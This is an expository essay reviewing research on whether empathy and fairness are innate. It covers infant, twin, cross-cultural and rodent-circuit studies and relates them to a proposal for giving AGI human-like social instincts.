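A preference for kindness might appear before a child can do anything kind. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that struggled to climb a hill. One shape pushed it up and another pushed it down. Given a choice between the two, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. The original laboratory and at least one other later repeated the result, but at least three teams could not. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a larger replication across many laboratories, then found evidence against the preference in this test. The effect may be weaker than the first results implied, emerge later, or not exist. Even a solid preference at six months could be learned, since a six-month-old has already had a great deal of help from other people.

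Twin studies examine why some people are more empathic than others. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If the two kinds of twins share their surroundings equally, any extra similarity between identical twins points to genes. A rough formula gives the heritability, which is the proportion of the differences between people that goes with differences in their genes:

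heritability ≈ 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

In *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy* (2008), Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues followed 409 pairs of twins in Colorado from 14 to 36 months of age. Mothers and examiners pretended to hurt themselves, for instance by catching a finger in a clipboard or a suitcase. They acted out the pain for 30 seconds, let it subside over the next 30 and avoided eye contact with the child. Observers then rated from video how concerned each child looked and how hard the child tried to find out what was wrong.

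At 14 months, the average correlation was 0.35 for identical twins and 0.32 for fraternal twins, so the formula gives a heritability of only 0.06. At 36 months, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.19, which gives 0.28, close to the 25% in Knafo and colleagues' fuller model of how empathy developed over time. They also found that genetic influence on the common factor behind all their measures of empathy was zero at 14 and 20 months, 34% at 24 months and 47% at 36 months. The 24-month estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from zero to 74%. Over the same period, the influence of the twins' shared environment fell from 69% to zero.

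The absence of a genetic effect at 14 months doesn't rule out an inborn drive, which could mature late or have no visible effect until a child understands that someone else is hurt. The study also suggests that compassionate behaviour may not follow automatically from compassionate feeling. More empathic children helped and comforted people more, but the environment explained most of that connection.

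In studies across a wider range of ages, genes seem to matter more for sharing feelings than for understanding them. *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy* (2020), which combines many twin studies, puts heritability at 48.3% for emotional empathy (interval 41.3% to 50.6%) and 26.9% for cognitive empathy, or understanding other people's emotions (interval 18.1% to 35.8%). Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019), in *Shared Environment Effects on Children’s Emotion Recognition*, tested how well 344 seven-year-old twins recognised emotions in faces and voices, and identical twins were no more alike than fraternal ones. Their sample included only 59 identical pairs, so it could easily have missed a modest genetic effect.

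This is roughly what we would expect if an innate drive made people care about feelings that they learn to recognise. Heyes objects that the behaviour twin researchers measure mixes emotional matching with other things, and that the genes might affect social motivation or the control of emotion instead. That is a good defence of her claim about matching, but it doesn't weaken Byrnes's proposal, because a developer would hope to find an inherited social motivation.

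More generally, heritability doesn't measure innateness. Genes give nearly everyone ten fingers, but the heritability of finger number is low because many people with fewer lost them in accidents. A learned skill can be highly heritable if genes affect how easily people learn it. Twin studies can therefore show that genes influence empathy without showing that they build a circuit for it. Researchers also haven't found a gene that would lead them to such a circuit. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy*, a study of 46,861 customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe, attributes about 11% of the differences in questionnaire scores to the genetic variants it covered. No single variant passed the test for statistical significance.

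### Children who don't seem to care

Some children show little guilt or concern when others are upset, a pattern psychologists call callous-unemotional traits. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues used teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old British twins to estimate that genes accounted for 67% of the difference between the most callous children and the rest. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Psychopathy*, a meta-analysis of 16 separate twin samples, covers psychopathic traits more broadly. Overall, both genes and experiences that twins don't share explained the variation, while their shared environment explained none of it.

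Callous children still learn to speak, plan and predict what other people will do. This suggests that the ability to learn isn't enough to make someone care about others, and that something else, which varies with people's genes, is also needed. That could be a drive towards compassion, or something less specific, such as a normal capacity for fear or distress, without which a child would have little feeling to share. The twin results can't distinguish these possibilities. They also don't show that compassion would develop regardless of upbringing, because the children studied grew up in a fairly ordinary range of homes.

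### Would a learner come to empathise by default?

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Beren Millidge argues that empathy needs no special drive, because what a brain learns about its own rewards generalizes to other people's. Storing every concept twice, once for oneself and once for other people, would prevent this, but he argues that it would be wasteful. The same generalization in a separate predictor, which prepares the body's reflexes, makes me flinch when you hit your thumb.

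Millidge expects this effect to be stronger for those who resemble us, and cites evidence that people empathise less with a species the longer ago its ancestors split from ours. He accepts that understanding a mind is different from empathising with it. A machine that could look up the exact value of every situation, instead of learning to estimate it, might simulate your thoughts perfectly and feel nothing. He explains psychopathy by arguing that psychopaths tend to have blunted emotions and poor self-control in general, and don't simply lack empathy. If he is right, an AI with a purely selfish reward function might acquire some concern for people without designers having to build it in. He hopes that training on human text would bring its concepts of people and of itself close together, but worries that running in a data centre, without a body, would keep them apart.

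Byrnes replies that learning would soon correct the spillover, and in *Against empathy-by-default* he compares the case to tofu and feta. They look alike, and you can pick up either with a fork, but nobody who has tasted both likes feta because they like tofu. He concedes that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged. He also accepts that the concepts of my happiness and yours still overlap after the feelings have separated, and thinks evolution may have used that overlap in a dedicated mechanism.

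One of Byrnes's readers suggested that the spillover may not be a mistake. A small child depends on other people, and contented parents are more likely to feed and comfort her, so their happiness predicts her own. Byrnes answered that people drop childhood habits once they stop making sense. He wasn't allowed to drive as a child, but that didn't put him off driving when he was old enough. He also said that teenagers are notorious for ignoring their parents' happiness while they still depend on them. The reader responded that being kind continues to benefit people in nearly every setting, and that they stay kind because they correctly predict this. On that view, a machine's concern for others would last only as long as being kind benefited the machine.

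Millidge also cites a brain-imaging study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian Arab adolescents. Their brains at first responded similarly to the suffering of both groups, then less to the other side's and more to their own side's. He treats the initial response as default empathy that learning later suppresses. But it may mean only that the brain has registered the suffering, which Byrnes's circuit would also need to do before it could make that suffering feel either unpleasant or gratifying.

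Yi Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, changed people's concern for a stranger by tying rewards to the stranger's feelings. They ran four online experiments with a total of 1,500 American adults. According to *How the Brain Learns to Care*, Wachtel's account for the researchers' university, participants saw a cartoon character enjoy or suffer ordinary events, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle, and after each scene they saw their own score go up or down. The character's happiness predicted gains for some participants and losses for others.

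Participants who had profited from the character's happiness later reported more empathy for the character in new scenes, even with no points at stake. They also worked harder for rewards when they could see the character happy. In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character, and sometimes choosing the card the character preferred lost them points. Those who had learned to connect the character's happiness with gains were more likely to choose that card anyway, or took longer to decide against it. Wachtel calls the effect "subtle but meaningful".

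The result fits Heyes's view, since a few pairings with reward changed how much people empathised. It also fits Byrnes's, since he expects someone to become more of a "friend" when good things happen around them. It doesn't settle the argument about defaults, because the participants already had a lifetime of social experience. The study shows that rewards can raise or lower an adult's concern, but not that they could create it in a learner that had none. A few new scenes without points are also a much less demanding test than years of friendship without material gain.

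### A formula for fairness

Fairness may look easier to copy, because economists have already written it as something like a reward function. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt propose that people value their own payoff but dislike inequality. For two people, the formula is:

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here x is what you get, y is what the other person gets, and U is how much you value the outcome. The envy weight α sets how much you mind having less than the other person, and the guilt weight β sets how much you mind having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume β is between zero and one and never larger than α.

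Economists often study fairness with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The responder can accept, in which case both get their shares, or refuse, in which case neither gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept any offer above zero.

Suppose the sum is 10 units, the responder's envy weight (α) is 0.5, and the proposer offers s, which is less than half. The proposer keeps 10 − s and ends up ahead by 10 − 2s. The responder values the offer at s − 0.5 × (10 − 2s), which simplifies to 2s − 5. Refusing is worth zero, so the responder refuses any offer under 2.5. For example, an offer of 2 is worth −1 and an offer of 3 is worth +1. For any α, the lowest acceptable offer is 10α / (1 + 2α), which is 3.33 when α is 1 and stays below 5 however envious the responder is.

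The guilt weight, β, matters most when nobody can refuse the split. Once the person dividing the money has more than half, each further unit they keep gains them 1 but loses them 2β, because the gap widens by two. They therefore split the money equally if β is above 0.5 and keep everything if it is below 0.5.

In a machine, the guilt weight would lead it to give up an advantage over people, while the envy weight would make it willing to destroy things to bring down someone who was ahead, as when a responder gives up 2 units so that the proposer loses 8. Researchers have already given simple AI agents a version of this formula. A designer can set either weight to zero, but one who wants to copy what evolved would need to know which of the two is innate.

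### Children, villagers and monkeys

Peter Blake and colleagues studied both kinds of inequality in *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies* (2015). They tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter divided sweets between two children, and one child could pull one handle to accept the division or a second handle to refuse it. If the child refused, neither got any sweets. In some trials the deciding child would get one sweet and the other child four, and in others the reverse.

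By middle childhood, children in all seven societies refused divisions that left them with less. Only older children in three of the societies, Canada, Uganda and the United States, refused divisions that left them with more. So envy develops in very different cultures, while guilt at having more seems to depend on where a child grows up. This is awkward for the proposal, because innate circuits seem least likely to supply on their own the part of fairness that a designer would most want in a machine. Envy might not be innate either. Children everywhere have siblings or playmates who take more than their share, so they could have learned envy from years of experience by middle childhood.

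Adults vary even more. In the early 2000s, Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported the results of ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies. The average offer ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost never refused an offer, even a low one. Offers tended to be higher in societies with more market trade and in those where people depended more on cooperation to make a living.

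Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders refused offers of more than half. The formula can't explain these refusals. If a responder gets 6 units and the proposer keeps 4, the outcome is worth 6 − 2β to the responder, which is above zero when β is less than one. Henrich's team pointed to local gift-giving customs, under which accepting a large gift creates an obligation to the giver.

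Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal's *Monkeys Reject Unequal Pay* (2003) seemed to show that a sense of fairness is much older than human culture. Capuchin monkeys trained to trade tokens for food usually accepted a piece of cucumber, but often refused it after they saw a partner get a grape. In 2006, Peter Roma and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect, as other teams have too. They offered a simpler explanation, that a monkey that expects a grape finds cucumber disappointing whether or not another monkey is there. In 2024, Oded Ritov and colleagues pooled data from similar tests on many species and found no evidence that animals refuse food because of inequality.

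Even if the effect were real, it wouldn't match Fehr and Schmidt's formula. In the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses an offer makes the two players equal, because both get nothing. A monkey that refuses the cucumber widens the gap, because its partner still has the grape. This looks more like a protest or a tantrum than an attempt to make things equal, and it resembles the plain frustration that Byrnes uses to explain envy.

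### Three explanations of fairness

Evolution may have given people a dedicated drive that compares payoffs and makes inequality unpleasant. Envy appeared across Blake's seven societies, which supports this theory, and such a drive would be convenient to copy. However, the theory would have to explain why monkeys probably lack the drive and why people care so much about intentions. In experiments by Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, responders refused the same low offer far more often when the proposer could have offered an equal split than when the proposer had no alternative. If the drive only compared payoffs, people would refuse equally often in both cases.

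Fairness could instead be a by-product of other social instincts. Someone who feels sympathy for a friend doesn't enjoy taking most of the cake, and someone who wants approval has a reason to be seen sharing it. A stingy proposer angers the responder, who for the moment sees the proposer as an "enemy" who deserves to lose 8 units. This explains why intentions matter, and it requires no circuits beyond those Byrnes already proposes. It also predicts that, when nobody is watching, people will be less fair to strangers they will never meet. But it makes few precise predictions, because nobody has worked out what makes someone switch between seeing a person as a friend and as an enemy.

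On a third view, fairness is a cultural norm. People learn how their community divides things and feel bound to do the same. This view best explains the refusals in Papua New Guinea and why guilt at having more appears late and only in some places. It doesn't explain why children in many cultures object to getting less, or why anyone feels bound by a norm at all.

The evidence best fits a combination of these explanations. People everywhere seem to dislike getting less than others, perhaps because of ordinary frustration and anger. Approval and sympathy give them reasons to share, and they learn from their culture how much to share. An AI with copied instincts might then have these motives but no standards of fairness. Whether it became generous would depend on whose norms it learned, and on whether it learned norms the way children do.

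### Carruthers and the machinery for learning

Carruthers believes that children are born with special equipment for learning norms. He describes human nature as "culture-enabling". Besides drives, his candidates for innate machinery include a faculty for language, another for understanding minds, biases in how people learn from others, and emotional mechanisms that help them absorb their culture's values quickly. They may also include "tribal" motives, both friendly and hostile, and a tendency to stereotype social groups.

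He believes that evolution often builds specialised learners, and one of his examples is the Saharan desert ant. The ant wanders across featureless ground until it finds food, then walks almost straight back to its nest. It does this by keeping a running record of its direction, which it gets from the sun, and its distance, which it estimates from its steps. The ant learns where its nest is, but only a system designed for navigation could learn it this way.

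Carruthers also doubts that simple association explains even the classic conditioning experiments. If experimenters double both the delay between a signal and a reward and the time between trials, an animal doesn't need more rewards to learn the connection. A theory in which each pairing strengthens a link a little would predict slower learning over longer delays. This challenges the kind of learning Heyes relies on, but her central claim, that experience teaches people which feelings go with which expressions, could still be true if the learning rule were different.

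Carruthers judges whether an ability is innate by asking whether evolution would have favoured it, whether people acquire it in very different surroundings, and whether it appears in infancy before there has been much chance to learn it. He draws his conclusions from these signs together, though each has weaknesses. The trouble with the helper experiment shows how uncertain evidence from infants can be, and Heyes's figures on mirroring show how much babies can learn in a few months.

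If Carruthers is right, the consequences for a social-instinct AGI depend on where in the brain the machinery is. Byrnes can accommodate some of this machinery. His account of how a gosling learns to follow its mother, for example, involves specialised learning without a specialised cortex. A child's tendency to copy admired people may likewise come from wanting their approval. But if the faculty for understanding minds or the mechanism for absorbing values is part of the cortex, copying only the Steering Subsystem would leave it out.

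A powerful general learner might make up for a missing faculty by working out from scratch how people think, but a missing mechanism for absorbing values would be harder to replace. The machine might know all its society's rules about sharing, and predict who would object to a breach, without coming to regard the rules as its own. A developer could try to copy that mechanism too, but the way people take on their group's values may be closely linked to the tribal motives on Carruthers's list. If so, a machine that learned fairness as children do might also learn to be fair only to its own group.

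## What have experiments found about the circuits themselves?

Byrnes's hypothesis proposes several parts that researchers could look for in a brain: a detector for other people, a readout of their feelings, a value that ranges from enemy to friend, and a link from these to reward. Most of the relevant experiments use mice and rats, because researchers can switch chosen groups of cells on and off in a living rodent. In optogenetics, they give the cells a light-sensitive protein and control them through an optical fibre. In chemogenetics, they control the cells with a drug. If a mouse stops comforting its cagemates when researchers silence certain cells, those cells help to cause the comforting. Recordings are weaker evidence, because cells can be active during a behaviour without contributing to it. Measurements of c-Fos, a protein that many neurons make after a burst of activity, have the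 same limitation. Researchers take these measurements in slices of the brain after the animal dies.

### Detecting another animal

Zebrafish have a visual detector with a known route to the hypothalamus. A young zebrafish will follow a dot on a screen if the dot moves in short bursts, as a swimming fish does. In 2022 Johannes Kappel, Johannes Larsch, Herwig Baier and colleagues traced this attraction to cells in the thalamus that respond to fish-like movement. These cells get input from the optic tectum, a visual area in the midbrain, and pass signals to the hypothalamus. When the researchers destroyed either the tectum or this part of the thalamus, the fish were less attracted to each other but still moved away from neighbours that came too close.

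In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes guesses that the superior colliculus, the mammalian counterpart of the tectum, does much of this detection in human vision. In macaques, some cells there respond more to faces than to other objects within about 40 milliseconds. But in 2024 Gongchen Yu, Richard Krauzlis and colleagues found that these cells almost stopped responding when the researchers blocked the main route from the eye to the visual cortex. Face detection in primates may therefore depend partly on the cortex, which Byrnes believes starts out untrained. If the cortex only passes on simple features such as edges, his account might need only small changes.

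Mice rely more on touch to tell whether they have company. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult female siblings for up to five days. The longer the mice had been isolated, the more contact they sought when they met again, and an hour together was enough to satisfy the need that had built up over five days. In the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus, the team found one group of cells that was active while a mouse was alone and another that became active at the reunion.

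When the researchers switched on the isolation cells in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. They also avoided the place where this happened, which suggests that the activity was unpleasant. Silencing the same cells made isolated mice seek less contact. When the researchers switched on the reunion cells instead, mice preferred the place where this happened, and isolated mice sought less contact. Silencing the reunion cells made no difference, perhaps because the method reached only some of them.

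Mice separated from their siblings for three days by a perforated divider could hear and smell them, but later sought as much contact as mice that had been completely alone. Isolated mice sought less contact after running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, but a bare tunnel had no effect. The cloth reduced activity in more than 90% of the isolation cells and activated about 35% of the reunion cells. A second strain of mice showed no preference for the cloth, so touch may matter less to some mice than to others.

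A piece of cloth can partly satisfy this detector, so it is as crude as Byrnes expects innate detectors to be. The cells are also in the region where he would look first for the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. But they don't behave like a general flag, because they responded specifically to separation from siblings and reunion with them, and not in the same way to a strange female or a pup. They seem to serve a need for company, which differs from compassion because a lonely mouse can want a companion without caring how the companion feels.

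The companion can also belong to another species. In *Gentle stroking stimuli induce affiliative responsiveness to humans in male rats*, Okabe, Takayanagi and colleagues (2020) stroked rats for five minutes every other day over four or eight weeks. The rats became friendly towards the experimenter, and stroking activated the cells that release oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth, nursing and social bonds. Rats stroked after the age of seven weeks also made more of the high-pitched calls that researchers treat as a sign of pleasure.

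### Reading another animal's feelings

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, injected mice with melittin, a painful ingredient of bee venom, in the back of the neck, where they couldn't lick themselves. Their cagemates groomed them and licked the injury, mostly in the first 15 minutes, and did so less if the injection included a local anaesthetic. A mouse that had just comforted one injured cagemate spent as long comforting a second, so tiredness probably wasn't why it had stopped comforting the first. It more likely stopped because the first cagemate was feeling better.

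The comforters were under stress too. Those that watched from behind a transparent divider had more of a stress hormone in their blood than those that could touch the injured mouse. Comforters groomed and licked less when the researchers gave them a drug that blocks part of the stress response. So mice appear to catch their cagemate's distress, and their own distress then helps drive the comforting.

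Geng and colleagues traced comforting to cells in the hypothalamus that release the hormone vasopressin onto cells in the central amygdala. Destroying either group of cells reduced comforting, and activating either group produced it. Blocking the vasopressin receptor in the amygdala also reduced comforting, but blocking the oxytocin receptor there did not. Mice born without oxytocin comforted their cagemates normally. The amygdala cells also connect to the ventral tegmental area, a source of the dopamine signals involved in reward, and the team believes this connection makes comforting reinforcing.

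This is strong causal evidence for a comforting circuit, but the circuit may be very different from the one a developer would want to copy. When the researchers switched on the amygdala cells, mice groomed healthy cagemates as well as injured ones, and solitary mice made licking movements at nothing. The cells seem to produce some of the movements directly. Byrnes distinguishes fixed behaviours like these from the flexible pursuit of a goal, which his compassion/spite circuit is meant to explain. The mice also chose to spend time near an injured cagemate, and lost this preference when the cells were gone, so the circuit affects more than licking.

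The stress these mice shared lasted for minutes, much longer than Byrnes's momentary readout. The readout might trigger the longer reaction, but the experiments couldn't separate the two. Some of the best evidence for a readout comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, near where Byrnes would look for his body-reading predictors. In 2019 Maria Carrillo, Valeria Gazzola, Christian Keysers and colleagues found cells there that respond both when a rat is in pain and when it watches another rat receive a shock. Silencing this region made rats freeze less when they saw another rat being shocked. Heyes's Learned Matching could explain this result too.

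Weizhe Hong's lab at the University of California, Los Angeles, has studied how mice comfort companions that are stressed but not injured. In 2021 Ye Emily Wu, Hong and colleagues found cells in the medial amygdala that respond differently to stressed and calm companions. Activating one kind of cell there made mice groom their companions, through a connection to the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus. *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice*, a later paper from the lab, reports that mice comfort others more if a partner has previously comforted them. Receiving comfort also raised c-Fos, a marker of neural activity, in a part of the thalamus that handles touch, though this doesn't prove that the region causes the increase in comforting. Comforting in mice therefore has an identifiable circuit, but experience also influences it.

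Rodents also react to unresponsive companions. *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that mice pull on the tongues of anaesthetised cagemates, and that the cagemates then wake sooner. The team traced the behaviour to neurons that run from the thalamus to the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in reward. In *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, a commentary on similar experiments, Arakawa (2025) doubts that the mice intend to revive the other animal and suggests that oxytocin may just draw them towards it. A mouse could wake its cagemate by accident while investigating the animal's odd-looking mouth.

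### Friends, strangers and enemies

Byrnes cites an experiment on trapped rats as evidence that rodents help selectively. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues put a free rat in an arena with another rat shut inside a clear plastic tube. Only the free rat could open the door, and it had 40 minutes a day for 12 days to learn how. The researchers called a rat an opener if it opened the door at least three times, including on two consecutive days.

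All the free rats were males from a white strain. The trapped rats were either white too or from a black-and-white strain.

| Free rat's experience | Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with a white rat | That cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Lived with a white rat | White strangers | 10 of 12 |
| Had never met a black-and-white rat | Black-and-white strangers | 4 of 16 |
| Lived with a black-and-white rat | That cagemate | 5 of 7 |
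| Had once lived with a black-and-white rat for about two weeks | Black-and-white strangers | 8 of 12 |
| Grew up with black-and-white rats from birth | Black-and-white strangers | 5 of 8 |
| Grew up with black-and-white rats from birth | White strangers | 1 of 8 |

Rats that grew up in a foster family of another strain helped strangers of that strain and mostly ignored strangers of their own strain. They evidently had no inborn preference for their own strain, and a white rat's own white body didn't make other white rats familiar to it. Rats also extended their help from one individual to others that looked or smelled similar, which is how a friend value would spread if a predictor learned it. However, the fostered rats were unusually anxious, and the experiment had no comparison group of rats fostered within their own strain.

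Because the researchers controlled whom each rat lived with, the experiment is causal evidence that experience affects helping. It doesn't prove that rats care less about a stranger's distress. The two rats share the arena after the door opens, and pairs in which the free rat hadn't learned to open the door fought more. A rat might leave a stranger in the tube to avoid sharing the arena.

*Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior* (Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility with a perforated divider that made the trapped rat escape into a separate space. Five of eight rats learned to free a cagemate, and four of eight learned to free strangers from an unfamiliar strain. None of the eight rats with an empty tube learned to open it. In a second experiment, the strains swapped roles and the researchers included females. Of the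 56 rats, 31 learned to open the tube, again with no clear preference for cagemates.

With only eight rats in each group, four out of eight isn't reliably higher than the four out of 16 in the earlier experiment. Rats in the first experiment also freed strangers less consistently from day to day. But if the result holds up, familiarity mainly affects whether a rat wants to meet the one it frees, and the earlier experiment would be poor evidence for a switch that makes a friend's suffering matter more than a stranger's.

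Other rodent experiments suggest that helping isn't always selective. *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior* reports that mice groom stressed companions whether or not they know them. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a review of 80 studies, describes one in which adolescent rats, unlike adults, showed no preference for their own group. Only three of the 80 studies examined familiarity, so there is little evidence for general claims about whom rodents help.

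The circuit for the hostile side of the friend value is better known. In 2011 Dayu Lin, David Anderson and colleagues switched on cells in the ventromedial hypothalamus of male mice, and the mice attacked females and even an inflated glove. Smell appears to affect whether an encounter turns hostile. *Uncovering hidden prosocial behaviors underlying aggression motivation in mice and young children* reports that resident mice that had lost their sense of smell groomed intruders, and groomed them more if the researchers had put glue on the intruders' fur.

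An attack circuit doesn't make a rival's pain rewarding, though. A mouse will also bite a glove, which can't feel pain. Byrnes says he knows of no clear evidence that rats pursue another rat's suffering as a flexible goal, and he suggests that rodents may have only the compassionate half of the circuit he proposes. If so, researchers can't use rodents, the most useful laboratory animals, to study how the same signal could switch from unpleasant to rewarding.

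### What vole bonds reveal about oxytocin

Prairie voles form lasting bonds with particular mates. *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* describes a bonded vole as one that prefers its partner's company, attacks strangers and becomes distressed when they are separated. The bond combines affection for one animal with hostility to others, so it resembles the friend value more closely than mice's need for company does.

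For many years the evidence suggested that oxytocin causes prairie voles to form pair bonds. *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* notes that prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in their reward circuits than montane voles, which don't form pair bonds. Drug experiments seemed to confirm the connection. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* recounts that infusing oxytocin into a female's brain made her prefer a partner to a stranger, and that adding a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented this.

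Researchers then used gene editing to breed prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors, expecting them to have trouble bonding. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* reports that after a week with a mate, both males and females still preferred that mate to a stranger.

The gene-edited voles lack the oxytocin receptor from conception, so another system might take over as the brain develops. Giving a drug to an adult avoids this problem, but the drug can also affect other receptors. Vasopressin is one candidate for the other system, since blocking one of its receptors in male prairie voles before they mate can prevent both partner preference and aggression towards strangers. Oxytocin may still contribute to other relationships. The Transmitter's *Social reward*, a page of research news, summarises a finding that oxytocin strengthens friendships between voles by prompting them to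 drive outsiders away.

Knowing which hormone affects a social behaviour falls well short of knowing the algorithm needed to copy the instinct. For voles, a specification would have to include a rule for what makes one vole a partner and another a stranger, and a rule for how that difference changes what the animal finds rewarding. Experiments that add or remove oxytocin can't establish either rule on their own.

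### Is helping itself rewarding?

Rats sometimes give food to a partner when they gain nothing extra. In *Prosocial Choice in Rats Depends on Food-Seeking Behavior Displayed by Recipients*, Márquez and colleagues (2015) placed two rats in neighbouring mazes and let one rat control the doors in both. If that rat went to one side, only it received food, and if it went to the other, both rats did. The rats often chose to feed the partner, but only if the partner could show that it was trying to reach the food.

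This might mean that a rat recognises what its partner wants and finds it rewarding for the partner to get it, or equally that the partner's visible eagerness draws the rat to one side of the maze. Gachomba and colleagues (2022) tested 43 pairs in the same task and found that signals from submissive rats encouraged generous choices by dominant ones. This supports the idea that the partner's behaviour matters, but doesn't show how the other rat interprets it.

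Hernandez-Lallement, van Wingerden and colleagues (2015), in *Rats prefer mutual rewards in a prosocial choice task*, used a toy to check whether rats were simply attracted to the side where more food appeared. Rats chose to have food delivered to both compartments more often when the other one held a live partner than when it held the toy. Damage to the amygdala removes this preference, although these rats still choose a larger meal for themselves over a smaller one. But *Exploring rodent prosociality*, a review of these methods, points out that a generous choice in this task also lets the rat eat in company, which may itself be rewarding.

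A wish for company can't fully explain why rats free trapped rats. In the experiment with the divider, rats that had opened the door before were more likely to open it again, even though opening it left the two rats further apart. This suggests that they found something about the release rewarding. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) first trained rats to open the door. The rats then opened it sooner and more often for a cagemate than for an empty tube, which argues against curiosity about the door as the whole explanation.

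Some results favour the simpler explanations. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* (Ueno, Suemitsu and colleagues, 2019) concluded that mice that seem to rescue a cagemate from a tube are interested in the tube itself. *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats* (Wan, Kirkman and colleagues, 2021) gave rats repeated choices between sugar pellets and 30 seconds with a familiar rat. The rats worked for both, but the study found no evidence that the rats gave up food for the other rat's benefit.

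Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, note another objection, that a rodent may help because it finds the other's alarm unpleasant or takes it as a warning of danger to itself. In Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues' experiment, trapped rats from familiar and unfamiliar strains made similar numbers of alarm calls in the groups with usable recordings, so noise alone can't explain why rats helped selectively there, though it might explain some of the helping. The distinction matters because a rat that opens the door to stop an unpleasant call would be just as satisfied if something muffled the call, while a compassionate rat would still want its companion to be free.

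Looking for the source of the reward, Ruzal and colleagues also found that the nucleus accumbens was no more active than usual in rats tested with the divider, although it is normally active when the rats can meet afterwards. Silencing it with chemogenetics reduced friendly contact but didn't stop rats from freeing each other. The rewards from company and from helping therefore seem to depend on partly different circuits. Activity in the olfactory bulbs, the basal forebrain and part of the frontal cortex rose with the number of times a rat had opened the door, but the team hasn't shown that any of these areas causes the helping.

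Researchers know more about how the brain makes parents seek out their young. In 2014 Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues identified cells in the medial preoptic area of mice that produce a small protein called galanin. Killing these cells disrupted parental care, while activating them in males that would normally attack pups made the males groom the pups instead. In 2018 Johannes Kohl, Dulac and colleagues found that one of the cells' connections promotes the movements of grooming, while another, to the ventral tegmental area, makes mice work harder to reach pups.

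Those experiments are probably the clearest evidence that fixed circuits in the hypothalamus can make caring for another animal a goal. A developer would be more interested in the connection that motivates the parent than in the one that moves its tongue. But the parenting circuit avoids much of the symbol grounding problem that Byrnes is trying to solve, because innate detectors can recognise pups directly by their distinctive smells and cries, and a parent mouse doesn't have to work out that a pup feels, for example, humiliated.

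Several other rodent circuits connect social contact to reward. Liu and colleagues' reunion cells send dense connections to the ventral tegmental area, and dopamine rises in the nucleus accumbens when isolated mice meet again. Boosting dopamine there made the mice seek more contact. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which blocking connections from the amygdala to the hypothalamus made social contact less rewarding for mice.

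Grooming releases opioids, the brain's own relatives of morphine, in monkeys and apes, according to *From Sweeping to the Caress*. Morphine makes them groom less, as if the drug had already met the need, while blocking opioids makes them more inclined to seek grooming. This is causal evidence from animals much closer to humans, but it is again about the pleasure of contact more than concern for another's welfare.

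### Evidence from people

In 2008 Keise Izuma and colleagues found that the striatum became more active both when people won money and when they learned that others thought well of them. This fits Byrnes's Approval Reward, but the approval could have been rewarding either because of an innate circuit or because the participants had learned over the years that approval brings other benefits.

Some evidence from humans also supports the friend value. In 2006 Tania Singer and colleagues had volunteers play a money game with two actors, one fair and one unfair, and then scanned the volunteers while the actors received painful shocks. When the unfair player was hurt, men's pain-related areas responded less and their nucleus accumbens responded more, especially if they wanted revenge. This looks very much like the reversal that Byrnes's circuit should produce. However, the scans couldn't show what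 caused the reversal, and the men may have been pleased to see justice done.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the method used for both results, is badly suited to the parts of the brain that Byrnes most needs to observe. It measures changes in blood oxygen, which peak about five seconds after neurons become active, so it can't follow the brief shifts of attention in his hypothesis. A typical scan divides the brain into cubes two or three millimetres across, each of which can contain hundreds of thousands of cells. The human hypothalamus is about the size of an almond, and many of its nuclei are only a few millimetres wide.

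If friend cells and enemy cells lie side by side, a scanner will average their activity, so responses to a friend and to an enemy could produce the same signal. The brainstem is even harder to image, because it moves slightly with each heartbeat and nearby air spaces distort the magnetic field. The locus coeruleus, a brainstem nucleus that Byrnes thinks controls arousal, has only about 30,000 neurons. Stronger scanners can measure cubes of tissue about a millimetre wide, which helps researchers find a nucleus but doesn't let them separate the cell types within it.

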